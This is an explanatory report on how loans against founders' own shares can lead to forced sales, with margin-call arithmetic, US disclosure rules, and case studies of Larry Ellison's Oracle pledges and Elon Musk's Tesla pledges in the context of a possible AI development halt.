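# Founders' loans against their own shares, and whether forced sales would deter a halt to AI development

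## How a loan against a founder's shares can end in a forced sale

Founders of successful technology companies usually keep most of their wealth in their companies' shares. To raise cash, they can sell some shares or borrow against them, pledging them to the lender as security. The founder still owns the pledged shares and usually still votes them, but the lender may sell them if the founder breaks the terms of the loan. A fall in the share price can leave the pledged shares worth too little relative to the debt, in which case the lender asks for more security. If the founder has no more to give, the result is a forced sale, made either by the lender or by the founder to satisfy the lender.

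Larry Ellison of Oracle, Elon Musk of Tesla and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank have all borrowed against their shares and staked a great deal on AI. Suppose one of them came to favor a development halt, an announced decision to stop training or releasing more capable AI systems for a time or until some condition is met. Investors who had paid for growth would probably sell, pushing the share price down. A lender might then sell the leader's pledged shares near their lowest price, making the loss more than a paper one. How much this risk adds to a leader's reluctance depends on the terms of the loan and on what else the leader could offer the lender.

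### Why founders borrow instead of selling

Tax is a large part of why founders borrow against their shares instead of selling them. In the United States, shareholders owe capital gains tax, a tax on the rise in an asset's value, only when they sell. A founder who got shares for almost nothing would owe tax on nearly the whole sale price. Borrowed money is not income, so it is not taxed. If the founder borrows and keeps the shares until death, a strategy nicknamed "buy, borrow, die", the heirs' taxable gain is measured from the shares' value at that time, so they can sell them largely free of capital gains tax.

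Underwood and Yost (2023), in *CEOs' Capital Gains Taxes and Share Pledging*, tested how much the tax due on a sale affects pledging. They collected pledges by hand from the 2006 to 2019 filings of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US stocks, and estimated how much of each chief executive's stake would go to tax if it were sold. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that tax burden was associated with a 30.5% higher likelihood of pledging, relative to the average, and 18.7% more pledged shares. Chief executives with high tax burdens who pledged also sold fewer shares, which is consistent with borrowing in place of selling.

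A founder who pledges shares instead of selling them also keeps the votes attached to them, which may matter even more. Insiders must report an open-market sale within two business days, and investors may read it as a loss of faith, whereas a pledge is disclosed only in a later company filing, as Fabisik (2019) points out in *Why do U.S. CEOs pledge their own company's stock?* A founder who sold a very large block would also push the price down while selling. The average pledge in Fabisik's data is about 60 times as large as the same executive's average open-market sale in the preceding year.

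A few founders borrow to buy more shares in their own company. Fortune (2024) described how Ghamsari, a co-founder of the lending platform Blend, borrowed against his Blend shares mostly to buy more of them before the company went public. A founder who does this has more to lose if the share price falls, and also has a debt to repay.

The lender receives interest and, if the borrower defaults, shares that are easy to price and usually easy to sell. Rates are therefore low. Underwood and Yost say they are often 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark such as LIBOR, an interbank rate since discontinued. In return, lenders often require pledged shares worth 1.5 to 2 times the loan, and sometimes more than 4 times for a large loan against a small company's stock. The borrower normally keeps the right to vote the shares. Under the SEC's Rule 13d-3, a bank that wants to avoid counting as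 an owner of the pledged shares must, among other conditions, leave the power to vote them with the borrower until default.

### Margin accounts, term loans and prepaid forwards

The simplest arrangement is a margin account, a brokerage account in which the broker lends against whatever securities the account holds. *Considerations for Company Insiders When Contemplating Pledging Shares* (2023), a guide by the law firm Orrick, lists margin accounts and home purchases as typical reasons for insiders to pledge shares. The broker's standard agreement sets the terms, and the customer has little room to negotiate.

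A founder who wants hundreds of millions of dollars is more likely to negotiate a term loan, as Ellison did. One or more banks lend a fixed sum for a fixed period against a named block of shares, and the contract sets how far the shares may fall, how long the borrower has to respond and what else the lender can claim. As *An Introduction to Margin Lending* explains, many loans are "full recourse", meaning that if the shares fall to zero, the borrower still owes the whole debt and may have to sell other assets. Under a limited-recourse loan, the lender can claim only the pledged portfolio, so it examines that portfolio more closely before lending. Some loans let the lender demand repayment at any time, whatever the share price. Banks also offer credit lines, where the founder pledges shares at the start and draws the money later, if at all.

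In a prepaid forward sale, the founder takes cash now and promises to deliver shares, or their value in cash, on a later date. This resembles a loan but divides the risk differently. In the usual version, the prepaid variable forward, the number of shares due depends on the price on that date, within a floor and a cap. If the price is below the floor, the founder hands over all the shares covered by the contract and owes nothing more, so the bank bears the loss. The bank takes any gain above the cap. Fabisik describes the contract as a hedge combined with a loan that has no interest payments during its term. The bank has little reason to ask for more collateral when the price falls, and research that Fabisik cites suggests lenders may advance 80% to 90% of the value of shares with this sort of protection. But the founder gives up much of any rise in the share price, which may be why few choose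 it.

### The arithmetic of a margin call

A lender watches the loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt divided by the current market value of the shares that secure it. The contract names a trigger ratio, the level at which the lender may demand repayment or more collateral. That demand, which the borrower must meet within a short time, is the margin call. Write D for the debt, N for the number of pledged shares, P for the share price and T for the trigger ratio. The loan-to-value ratio is D / (N × P). Setting it equal to T and solving for P gives the trigger price, the share price at which the loan reaches its trigger ratio:

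trigger price = D / (N × T)

Suppose a founder pledges 100 million shares at $100 each and borrows $2.5 billion. The shares are worth $10 billion, so the loan-to-value ratio starts at 25%. If the trigger ratio is 40%, the trigger price is $2.5 billion / (100 million × 0.40), or $62.50, which is 37.5% below the starting price.

That percentage is 1 − 25/40, so it depends only on the two ratios. Fabisik quotes a similar estimate from research on Taiwan. If a founder borrows 60% of the shares' value and the lender requires collateral worth at least 120% of the debt (a trigger ratio of about 83%), a 28% fall leads to a margin call. Unpaid interest raises the trigger price. If our founder lets $200 million of it build up, the trigger price rises to $67.50 even if the stock price stays the same. Fortune reported that rates on these loans generally float, so the borrower does not control how fast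 interest grows.

At $62.50 the pledged shares are worth $6.25 billion. The lender will usually want the ratio well below 40% again. Call the target R, and suppose it is the original 25%. If the founder sells x shares and hands over the proceeds, the debt falls to D − xP and the pledged block to N − x shares. Setting the new ratio equal to R and solving for x gives:

shares to sell = (D − R × N × P) / (P × (1 − R))

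In the example, this is $937.5 million / ($62.50 × 0.75), or 20 million shares. The founder could instead repay part of the debt from other money, or add shares or cash to the collateral (a top-up). A top-up in shares takes D / (R × P) − N shares, which is 60 million in the example.

| Response at $62.50 | Debt afterwards | Pledged shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 20 million pledged shares for $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | 80 million |
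| Repay $937.5 million from other money | $1.56 billion | 100 million |
| Add 60 million shares worth $3.75 billion | $2.5 billion | 160 million |

Any of these brings the ratio to 25% and the trigger price down to about $39, but the sale also creates the tax bill that the loan was meant to avoid. Since all the proceeds go to the lender, the founder has to pay the tax with other money. At a federal rate of 23.8%, on shares that cost almost nothing, the tax is about $300 million.

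Topping up the collateral avoids the tax and loss of votes that come with selling, but it takes three times as many shares, which the founder must already own. The unpledged reserve is everything a borrower could still add, in shares and cash. A founder who owned only the original 100 million shares has no shares in reserve. One with another 300 million could keep adding until all 400 million were pledged, and would reach the trigger ratio with no shares left to add only at $15.63, 84% below the starting price. The useful figure is therefore the debt as a percentage of everything the founder could pledge, which for this second founder is 6.25% at the start.

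This calculation optimistically assumes that the founder can sell 20 million shares without moving the price. If the selling pushes the price steadily from $62.50 to $50, the shares fetch $56.25 on average. The debt then falls only to $1.375 billion, the remaining 80 million shares are worth $4 billion, and the ratio is 34% instead of 25%. The new trigger price is about $43, so a further fall of 14% brings a second margin call. If the selling drove the price down to about $44.60, the second call would come immediately, even though the founder had sold all the required shares.

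### What happens after the call

After a margin call, the contract determines how soon the lender can sell. Brokers' standard agreements commonly let the broker sell at once. Negotiated loans tend to give the borrower a few business days to add company stock, put up different collateral or pay the loan down. The lender can also waive the call, or loosen the terms in exchange for cash, more shares or a higher rate. A lender with a huge block of shares has a reason to wait, since selling them quickly would reduce the value of its own collateral, though expecting other lenders to sell first is a reason to hurry.

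If the borrower and lender can't reach a deal, the lender can take the shares. In August 2025 JPMorgan Chase and Royal Bank of Canada seized more than $82 million of stock that Dave Schaeffer had pledged in the internet service provider Schaeffer founded in 1999, according to Bloomberg Law's *Margin Calls Force CEO to Shed Majority of Stock* (2025). Much of the trouble came from Schaeffer's commercial property, which had lost more than half its value since 2022. Schaeffer had been selling record amounts of stock to pay down the property debts, and then the stock plunged too. A founder can use up an unpledged reserve for reasons unrelated to the company whose shares secure the loan.

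Securities law slows some of these sales. Directors, officers and major shareholders generally count as affiliates of the company, and someone who takes shares from an affiliate to resell them may count as an underwriter, with the legal duties of a firm that distributes securities to the public. A federal appeals court held in 1960 that even a pledge was a "sale" for this purpose, as *The Ability of Pledgees to Dispose of Securities Under Rule 144* recounts. Rule 144 later set conditions under which sellers are not treated as underwriters. It requires a holding period for restricted securities, usually six months and sometimes twelve, according to Morrison Foerster's *Margin Loans and Former SPACs*, and it caps how much an affiliate may sell in any three months.

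Lenders prepare for a forced sale before they make the loan. A lawyers' note on JD Supra describes a letter that they often obtain from the company whose shares are pledged. In it, the company confirms that the loan complies with its insider trading policy, promises to help remove resale restrictions from the share certificates, and agrees not to treat the lender as an affiliate in a foreclosure. A company that has signed such a letter therefore knows about the loan, even if the market does not.

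Insider trading law further complicates a forced sale for a founder planning a halt. US law forbids insiders to trade on important facts that the public does not have, but Rule 10b5-1 offers a defense for trades arranged before the insider learned them. *Question 120.09*, an answer from the staff of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, considers a person who borrows $1 million against $2 million of stock, does not add collateral after a margin call although able to, and lets the broker sell. The staff concluded that the defense is not available if the borrower keeps any discretion to add collateral or repay. A founder who had privately decided on a halt and let a lender sell before announcing it could not count on this defense. The problem would mostly go away once the decision was public.

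### What US law makes public

US law makes public only one of the three numbers behind a trigger price. Since late 2006, Item 403(b) of Regulation S-K, an SEC disclosure rule, has required a company to state how many shares each director, board nominee and named executive officer has pledged as security. Named executive officers are the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executives. The figure usually appears in a footnote in the proxy statement, the document a US listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The company does not have to disclose the debt, the lender or the trigger ratio.

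Even the count of shares has gaps. Underwood and Yost note that the requirement doesn't cover a large shareholder who is neither a director nor a named executive, although Item 403(c) separately requires the company to describe any pledge it knows of that could later change who controls it. Fabisik observes that an executive who unwinds a pledge shortly before the company's count date may also escape disclosure. Omitting a pledge that the rules cover can bring penalties, as it did for Carl Icahn. If a lender sells an executive's shares, though, the executive has to report the sale on Form 4, the SEC's form for insiders' trades, so the sale becomes public much sooner than the loan did.

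The count of pledged shares can also overstate what a founder owes, because a pledge may secure a credit line that the founder has never used. Osipov's *Larry Ellison pledged Oracle stock on loans* cites a Wall Street Journal warning that disclosed pledges may reflect how much an executive could borrow, not how much the executive owes. The SEC's *Item 403 of Regulation S-K* (2007), a set of staff answers, also counts a "negative pledge", which is only a promise to the lender not to transfer the shares or commit them elsewhere.

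In the invented example, an outsider who knew only that 100 million shares were pledged, and guessed the trigger ratio correctly, would still need to know the debt to work out the trigger price. It would be $25 if the debt were $1 billion and $87.50 if it were $3.5 billion, and there would be no trigger price if the credit line were undrawn. Press reports that multiply the number of pledged shares by the share price and call the result borrowing are giving the value of the collateral. Puleo and Kozlowski (2021), in *Asymmetric information and opportunism in insider share-pledging*, argue that the US rules make it easier for insiders to pledge shares on the basis of private information, and want companies to disclose each transaction.

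Disclosure of pledged shares could shrink. On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed limiting the definition of "named executive officers" to the chief executive and the finance chief (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026). Item 403(b) uses the pay rules' definition, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists Item 403 among the rules it would amend. The current rules stay in force for 2027 proxy statements. Under the proposal, Item 403(b) would probably still cover a founder who is chief executive or sits on the board, but it might no longer cover a highly paid head of research who does neither.

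### Which executives pledge, and what follows

Most chief executives do not pledge their shares. Fabisik searched proxy statements from 2007 to 2016 and found 528 chief executives with pledged shares, at 501 companies. About 7.6% of listed companies had such a chief executive in at least one year. These executives pledged 38% of their shares on average. The mean loan was $65 million and the median was $4.9 million, so a few very large borrowers pull up the average. Filings do not state the size of the debt, so Fabisik assumes a loan of half the share price when sorting executives by motive, and the loan sizes are best treated as estimates too.

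With other traits held at their averages, a founder had a 13.9% probability of pledging shares, compared with 2.8% for a non-founder. In 90.5% of cases the executive seemed to want cash while keeping the stake; 6.0% were buying more stock and 3.5% were hedging. These percentages depend on how the motives are defined (a looser test puts the buyers at 26.7%), but raising cash is the main motive under every definition. McLaughlin (2015) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. executives pledge stock for loans, raise margin call concern*, that most companies say they limit or prohibit pledging, but some boards make exceptions for their stars.

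The 2008 crash put many of these loans under strain at once. Of the 225 chief executives who had reported pledges that spring, only 70 traded at all between the end of May and the end of October, and 45 of those sold more than they bought. Fabisik infers that most met their margin calls without selling, which is plausible, though no filing shows who received a call. Among all chief executives who were net sellers, with or without pledges, an extra 13.9 percentage points of pledged shares (one standard deviation) was associated with returns 2.9 points lower. Because this comparison covers only sellers, it is much better evidence of how much damage the selling does than of how often a pledge leads to a sale.

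Fabisik tested whether the fear of a margin call changes how executives run their companies. The test compared 176 company-years in which a chief executive had borrowed against shares to raise cash and the industry was in a downturn with similar companies without pledges. Spending on research, capital investment and diversification showed no sign of greater caution. Perhaps these executives had plenty of spare collateral, or their boards constrained them. This is some evidence against the idea that pledges control executives' decisions, but it is not strong evidence about a halt, because the sample is small, the typical loan was modest, and trimming a research budget is a much smaller step than stopping work on a company's most valuable product.

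Bond investors seem to expect more caution from executives who pledge their shares than Fabisik found. *Share-pledging and the cost of debt* (Puleo, McDonald and Kozlowski, 2021) reports that companies whose executives pledge shares pay significantly lower yield spreads, the extra interest that lenders charge over safe debt, and suggests that investors expect these executives to take fewer risks. But Fabisik cites research on insiders at S&P 1500 companies that links pledging to more volatile share prices. Both could be right, because a manager may run the business carefully while the loan itself adds risk to the stock.

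Shareholders appear to object to large pledges more than to pledging itself. In October 2012 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, proposed opposing nearly all pledging. Shares in companies whose chief executives had pledged stock then did worse than others by 0.11% to 0.40%, perhaps because investors preferred that executives pledge their shares rather than sell them. A month later the firm narrowed its opposition to significant pledges, and companies whose chief executives had pledged more than 1% of all shares outstanding gained 0.5% to 1.0% relative to the rest.

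*Share Pledging*, a Boston College dissertation on S&P 1500 executives and directors from 2007 to 2020, found little evidence that pledging makes crashes more likely. It also found benefits for shareholders, including lower executive pay and fewer voluntary departures, but not at companies where managers held a high degree of control, as many technology founders do.

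## Larry Ellison's loans against Oracle shares

Larry Ellison co-founded the software company Oracle in 1977 and still owns about 1.16 billion of its shares, or 38% of the company. He has pledged more than a third of them to lenders. Oracle now rents data centers to AI developers, especially OpenAI, so its share price depends on those developers continuing to expand. The price fell by two-thirds between September 2025 and July 2026, even though AI development had not halted, and Ellison reported no forced sale. He can evidently withstand a very large fall without being forced to sell, but he had more spare collateral when that fall began than he has now.

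### How the pledges grew

Ellison rarely sells Oracle shares. He has relied on loans instead for billions of dollars of investments and for living expenses, according to Bloomberg's *Ellison’s Vow to Backstop Paramount Bid Would Reshape Wealth* (2025). In September 2014, the month he stepped down as chief executive, he had 250 million shares pledged as collateral, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by the blog Biznesslounge (2014). By then he had bought the Hawaiian island of Lanai and was sponsoring a sailing team in the America's Cup, which could cost a team more than $100 million.

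Ten years later, Ellison had 277 million shares pledged, The Information reported. Oracle's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2025), which contains its proxy statement, gives the total as 346 million on September 19, 2025. *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (Ehsan, 2026), which quotes the 2026 proxy statement, gives it as 413 million out of 1,158,375,174 on September 21, 2026. The total therefore rose by 136 million in two years, after rising by only 27 million in the previous ten.

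Oracle has said only that the loans fund "outside personal business ventures". The timing suggests that these include the media deals of Larry Ellison's son, David. The Information suggested that Larry Ellison may have borrowed against Oracle shares to back David's purchase of Paramount, the film and television company, in the summer of 2025. The 2026 increase came while the family was arranging to pay for a much larger company, Warner Bros. Discovery.

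The pledged shares are about 36% of Ellison's stake and almost 14% of all Oracle shares. Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 2.88 billion shares in June 2026, which would have given Ellison just over 40% of the company. His 38.2% stake in September implies a total of about 3.03 billion. Oracle has probably been issuing new stock to help pay for data centers, which reduces Ellison's percentage even if he sells nothing.

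### From the record price to the Warner Bros. deal

On September 10, 2025, Oracle's shares rose by more than a third, to a record of about $345. The company had forecast that booked revenue in its main cloud business would pass $500 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Larry Ellison becomes world's richest man as Oracle shares surge 40%*. Blockworks, a financial news site, attributed Oracle's new importance to a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computing power. Ellison's fortune grew by $101 billion that morning, to $393 billion, and he briefly overtook Musk as the world's richest person. Dawn's *Larry Ellison of Oracle edges toward richest person title* (2025) reported that Oracle ended the day worth $933 billion.

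Investors soon began to worry about the cost of the data centers. In December, Oracle's shares fell 11% after an earnings report, which cut Ellison's fortune by $24.9 billion in a day, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Drop Pressures Ellison After Warner Bros. Backstop Pledge* (2025). His 346 million pledged shares were by then worth about $69 billion, or $199 each. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore valued his unpledged shares at another $161 billion.

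That same month, Larry Ellison also guaranteed part of the funding for a takeover bid by David Ellison's company, Paramount Skydance, which had offered $108 billion in cash for Warner Bros. Discovery. Warner's board had chosen a rival agreement with Netflix and called Paramount's funding "illusory" because it was to come from a family trust that Larry Ellison could revoke (Fortune, 2025). His personal guarantee, given on December 22, was irrevocable and covered $40.4 billion of the equity financing plus any damages claims. He also promised not to revoke the trust, which owned about 1.16 billion Oracle shares, or make an "adverse transfer" of its assets while the deal was pending, according to the investment news site Oninvest.

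Ellison might need the same shares for both this guarantee and a top-up. The $40.4 billion he guaranteed was equal to 203 million shares at $199 each, but 354 million at the price Oracle reached the following July, or 44% of the shares he had left unpledged in September 2025. Bloomberg warned in December that the guarantee might force him to reduce his Oracle stake.

By late July 2026 the stock had fallen to $114, its lowest since April 2024. Benzinga's *Larry Ellison's Net Worth Craters as Oracle Stock Drops* (2026) put Ellison's fortune at about $166 billion, down more than $80.9 billion since the start of the year.

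Morgan (2026), in *Larry Ellison Cancels Oracle Sale of 50 Million Shares*, reported on September 14 that Ellison had dropped a plan to sell up to 50 million shares, or 4% of his stake, as worries about AI weighed on Oracle's stock. At the September 25 closing price of $137.10, 50 million shares would have brought in about $6.9 billion, or roughly $5.2 billion after federal tax if he had paid almost nothing for them. Cancelling the sale left him with more shares to pledge but several billion dollars less to spend or to repay lenders with.

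Later that month, investors learned from the 2026 proxy statement that Ellison had pledged another 67 million shares, worth about $9.2 billion. Oracle's stock fell, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record, according to *Verpfändung* (2026), a German market report. It also mentions new hacking attacks on Oracle's PeopleSoft software, so the pledge was probably not the only cause.

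The Warner deal closed on October 6. Ehsan reports that Warner's shareholders received about $31.02 a share in cash and that the combined company, Skydance, sold $47 billion of new stock at $12 a share. Bloomberg estimated that the Ellisons invested about $17 billion, well under half of what Larry Ellison had guaranteed. By October 21 Skydance's stock was 41% below the issue price. If the family paid $12 for all of its new shares, its $17 billion investment was then worth about $10 billion.

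On October 20 The Wall Street Journal, citing filings, reported that Ellison had also pledged Tesla and SpaceX shares that year to borrow more for the deal. The companies have not confirmed this, and the sizes of the pledges and loans are not public. The report is plausible because the extra Oracle shares were worth only $9.2 billion, and a bank would have lent only part of that. The rest of the $17 billion must have come from elsewhere, such as other collateral, unused room in older loans, or cash.

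### How far Oracle's price would have to fall

Oracle does not disclose how much Ellison owes or the trigger ratios in his loan contracts, so outsiders can only estimate his trigger price. The table applies the formula from the previous section to several possible debts, with 413 million shares pledged. The last column covers the case where he answers each margin call by pledging more Oracle shares, until he has pledged all 1.158 billion.

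| Debt | Trigger price at a 40% ratio | At a 50% ratio | At a 60% ratio | At a 50% ratio, with all his shares pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $30 | $24 | $20 | $9 |
| $10 billion | $61 | $48 | $40 | $17 |
| $15 billion | $91 | $73 | $61 | $26 |
| $20 billion | $121 | $97 | $81 | $35 |
| $25 billion | $151 | $121 | $101 | $43 |

Oracle closed at $131.14 on October 20, 2026. At a 50% trigger ratio, Ellison would face a margin call after a further fall of 63% if he owed $10 billion, or 26% if he owed $20 billion. If he owed more than about $27 billion, he would already have been past the trigger. At a 40% ratio, a further fall of 8% would lead to a margin call on a $20 billion debt.

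The July low of $114 helps narrow the range. At that price, the 346 million shares Ellison had pledged the previous September were worth $39.4 billion. If his trigger ratio was 50% and he had added no collateral since, any debt above about $19.7 billion would have led to a margin call. The limit would be $15.8 billion at a 40% ratio and $23.7 billion at 60%.

It is fairly clear that Ellison did not sell a large block of shares that summer. As a director, he would have had to report a sale within two business days, and he owned about 1.16 billion shares in both December 2025 and September 2026. Whether he had a margin call is much less clear, because he could have repaid some of the debt, persuaded a lender to waive the call, or quietly added collateral.

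If Ellison had owed $20 billion in July against 346 million shares at $114, his loan-to-value ratio would have been 50.7%, just over the trigger. Pledging another 67 million shares would have lowered it to 42.5%, and the public would not have known until the next proxy statement, which did report 413 million pledged shares. New borrowing for the Warner deal could also explain the increase, and the timing makes that more likely, but the share count alone doesn't show which happened. If all 413 million shares were already pledged in July, he could have owed up to $23.5 billion without exceeding a 50% ratio.

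He also seems to have borrowed much less than he could have when the stock was at its peak. At $345, the 346 million shares were worth $119 billion. Even a cautious bank would have lent 25% of that, or about $30 billion. But with a 50% trigger ratio, a loan of that size would have led to a margin call when the stock fell to about $173, long before July. Either Ellison borrowed much less than this, or he repaid debt and added collateral over the next ten months.

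These estimates treat the debt as one loan secured by one block of shares. But Oracle refers to "loans", and each may have its own collateral and trigger ratio. For example, if Ellison owed $8 billion against 100 million shares and $12 billion against the other 313 million, the total would still be $20 billion against 413 million shares. At a 50% ratio, however, the first loan would have a trigger price of $160 and the second about $77. The first lender could then have demanded more collateral in October, even though the trigger price calculated from the totals is $97.

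Undrawn credit lines perhaps complicate Ellison's case less than those of other founders, because Oracle describes his debts as term loans, which borrowers usually draw in full at the start.

Ellison's strongest protection is the 745 million Oracle shares that he has not pledged, worth about $98 billion at the October price. A debt of $20 billion is only 13% of the value of his whole stake. If Oracle's share price fell by another two-thirds, as it did between September 2025 and July 2026, it would be about $43. At a 50% ratio, he would then face a margin call if he owed more than $9 billion, but he could meet it by pledging more Oracle shares unless he owed more than about $25 billion.

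That calculation assumes lenders would keep accepting more Oracle stock as its price fell. They already hold nearly 14% of the company as collateral, and a bank that doubted it could sell that much stock might ask for cash instead. Much of Ellison's other wealth could be falling at the same time, including his Tesla and SpaceX shares, on which other lenders reportedly have a claim.

### Why Oracle's board considers the pledges safe

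Oracle's 2025 proxy statement says that directors, executive officers and their immediate families may not pledge Oracle shares for debts or hold them in a margin account, with a minor exception for pledges that already exist on the shares of a company that Oracle acquires. Ellison is exempt from the ban on pledging, but he may not hold shares in a margin account. No other director or executive officer has any pledged shares.

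The board's governance committee reviews Ellison's pledges every quarter and reports to the finance and audit committee and the full board. It looks at the main terms of the loans, the number of pledged shares compared with his stake and with all Oracle shares, the market price, and his ability to repay from other sources, so its members, unlike investors, know roughly where the trigger prices are. The committee sometimes takes outside advice. In 2025 it concluded that the arrangements did not pose a material risk to Oracle or its stockholders.

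This conclusion deserves some weight because the directors have seen the contracts. But they answer to shareholders, of whom Ellison is by far the largest, and quarterly reviews are infrequent for a stock that can move by a third in a day. They also answered a narrower question than the one that matters for a development halt, since pledging another 200 million shares might be a serious burden for Ellison without harming Oracle's other shareholders.

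One of the board's reasons is that Ellison has used the pledged shares only for personal term loans to fund outside business ventures. A term loan is safer than a loan the bank can call at any time, but his use of the money is less reassuring. After a margin call, a founder who has put borrowed money into a media company has to find a buyer before he can repay it, and Skydance's shares have lost much of their value.

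The board also says that none of the shares are in margin accounts. This rules out a broker's standard terms but not margin calls, since negotiated term loans usually have trigger ratios too. Press accounts have blurred this distinction. The Edge Singapore, for example, reported that the board said none of the pledges were for margin loans, which is a broader assurance than the proxy statement gives.

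Another reason is that Ellison does not use the pledged shares to "shift or hedge any economic risk" of owning Oracle stock. Shareholders may well like this, because he loses money when they do, but it also makes a forced sale more likely. Oracle's insider trading policy prohibits prepaid variable forwards, collars and put options, all of which could protect a borrower or lender from a fall in the price. Ellison therefore has to bear the whole fall, and his lenders have to rely on the collateral.

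The board adds that Ellison is the founder and largest stockholder, and that he owns more than 4,600 times as many shares as Oracle requires. The requirement is only 250,000 shares, and the 4,600 figure includes his pledged shares. Without them, the multiple would have been about 3,250 in 2025 and 2,980 in 2026, so he still has a large unpledged reserve. The size of his holding also has a drawback, because a lender that had to sell even a quarter of the pledged shares would put more than 100 million shares on the market.

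The most persuasive reason is the board's belief that Ellison can repay the loans "without resorting to the pledged shares". He might still have to sell unpledged Oracle shares, though. According to a Wall Street Journal estimate that Oninvest cited in 2026, Oracle made up 80% of his $212.9 billion fortune, which leaves about $43 billion in other assets. That would have covered any of the debts in the table. But since then he has reportedly pledged Tesla and SpaceX shares, and the family has put $17 billion into Skydance.

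Published estimates of Ellison's wealth are an unreliable basis for this kind of reasoning. Nairametrics (2026) reports that Bloomberg's estimate rose in one day because Bloomberg changed how it accounted for his pledged shares.

To repay $20 billion by selling Oracle shares that had cost him almost nothing, Ellison would need to sell about $26 billion of stock, because he would also owe federal tax on the gain. At the October price that is 200 million shares, more than 6% of the company, and selling them would surely push the price down. He could probably repay without selling the pledged shares, as the board believes, but he might have to make the large sale that he borrowed to avoid.

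Paying the interest is much easier. In September 2026 Oracle declared a quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share, which comes to about $2.3 billion a year for Ellison, or nearly $1.8 billion after federal tax. Interest at 6% on $20 billion would be $1.2 billion a year. As long as Oracle keeps paying the dividend, he can use it to pay the interest instead of letting unpaid interest add to his debt and raise his trigger price.

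The 2026 proxy statement, as quoted by Ehsan, repeats the board's wording about outside business ventures and Ellison's capacity to repay. By then he had pledged 19% more shares, and the share price was less than half its peak. The loans may still be safe, but the margin of safety is smaller than when the board first used those words.

### What a halt at OpenAI would mean for Ellison

Oracle's future revenue depends heavily on AI contracts. For the quarter that ended in February 2026, Oracle reported a backlog of $553 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Most of the quarter's increase came from large AI contracts. Ehsan gives a later backlog figure of $664 billion.

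OpenAI is the most important of these customers. *The House of Ellison is on the Brink* (Brock 2026), a critical essay on the family's finances, puts OpenAI's contract at $300 billion over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, which is more than Oracle's total revenue of $57.4 billion in fiscal 2025 and two-thirds of the $90 billion it expects in fiscal 2027. If most of the contract is still in Oracle's backlog, OpenAI accounts for nearly half of that backlog. Blockworks noted in September 2025 that OpenAI was a long way from making a profit, so its payments to Oracle depended partly on investors continuing to fund it.

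If AI development were halted, OpenAI would still owe Oracle whatever it had agreed to pay under the contract. It could keep running its existing models, which also takes a lot of computing power, but it would have less use for new data centers built to train larger models, and investors might be less willing to give it money. It would probably ask Oracle to delay or shrink the contract. Oracle could insist on full payment, but OpenAI might not be able to raise the money.

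Oracle has some protection. It said in the same results that it did not expect to raise extra funds for the new AI contracts, because customers were mostly paying in advance for the chips or supplying their own. But it still planned to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity during 2026. Brock put its credit rating in July at one notch above junk, the level at which many investors stop treating a company's bonds as safe. A long halt could therefore reduce Oracle's expected revenue and make its debts harder to refinance.

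How much further the shares would fall in a halt is uncertain, partly because they have already lost so much. They could fall well below their July low, because Oracle has borrowed and built on the strength of its AI contracts and would be worse off than if it had never signed them if the revenue never came. That risk remains even if investors had already stopped paying for the OpenAI contract, as they may have when the shares reached $114, cheaper than at any time since April 2024, well before the deal.

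Ellison does not run OpenAI and could not stop it from announcing a halt. He could argue against one in public, lobby officials, or have Oracle insist that OpenAI make its payments. He could also make a halt easier by backing a slower schedule, though this would reduce the revenue that supports the value of his pledged shares.

He has more power over Oracle itself, but not complete control. Oracle has a single class of stock, so his 38.2% stake gives him 38.2% of the votes. That is enough to call a special meeting, which takes 20%, but not enough to win a vote alone. Two chief executives run the company day to day, and eight of the 13 directors elected from the 2025 slate would be independent. If Ellison came to favor a halt and wanted Oracle to stop renting out computers for training, he would need to persuade the board to break or renegotiate Oracle's most valuable contracts. The AI developers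 might then move their work to another cloud company.

His loans are therefore more likely to affect how he responds to a customer's halt than whether the customer halts. If he owes $10 billion or less, even a severe fall in Oracle's share price would mostly cause paper losses and require him to pledge more shares. If he owes more than $20 billion, he could face a margin call soon after the halt is announced, and he would have a personal reason to oppose it or to refuse OpenAI easier terms.

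Ellison might also struggle to pledge more shares in time. Oracle requires him to clear every pledge in advance and to follow its insider trading policy. If OpenAI told Oracle privately that it was about to halt, Ellison might know before other investors did. Oracle's lawyers could then hesitate to approve new pledges, or a sale to pay down debt, until OpenAI announced the halt. In that case, he could add collateral or sell shares only after the price had fallen, and his lenders might give him only a few days to do it.

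## Elon Musk's loans against Tesla shares

Unlike Ellison, Elon Musk could order a development halt himself. He runs SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, and he holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He is also Tesla's chief executive and may have pledged more than 207 million of its shares as collateral. Tesla normally lets him borrow no more than $3.5 billion against them. At that limit, the share price would have to fall about 81% before the debt reached even 25% of the shares' value. But Tesla allows him to exceed the limit to pay certain taxes, and the tax on his 2018 stock options could be tens of billions of dollars.

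### How many shares Musk has pledged

Musk has borrowed against Tesla shares for more than a decade. Tesla's prospectuses used to disclose some of his debt occasionally, because some of his lenders also helped Tesla sell new shares. He owed those banks about $624 million in March 2017 and $507 million in May 2019. Since then, the best regular evidence of his borrowing has been the number of pledged shares in Tesla's yearly filings.

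| Date | Shares reported | Adjusted for later stock splits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 18.5 million | 277 million |
| December 2020 | 92.3 million | 277 million |
| June 2021 | 88.3 million | 265 million |
| March 2023 | 238.4 million | 238.4 million |
| March 2024 | 238.4 million | 238.4 million |
| December 2025 | 207.5 million | 207.5 million |
| September 2026 | 207.5 million | 207.5 million |

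Tesla split its shares five-for-one in August 2020 and three-for-one in August 2022. The reported number of shares Musk had pledged therefore rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2026, although the pledge shrank by a quarter after adjusting for the splits. The value of the pledged shares rose from about $7.7 billion to more than $73 billion.

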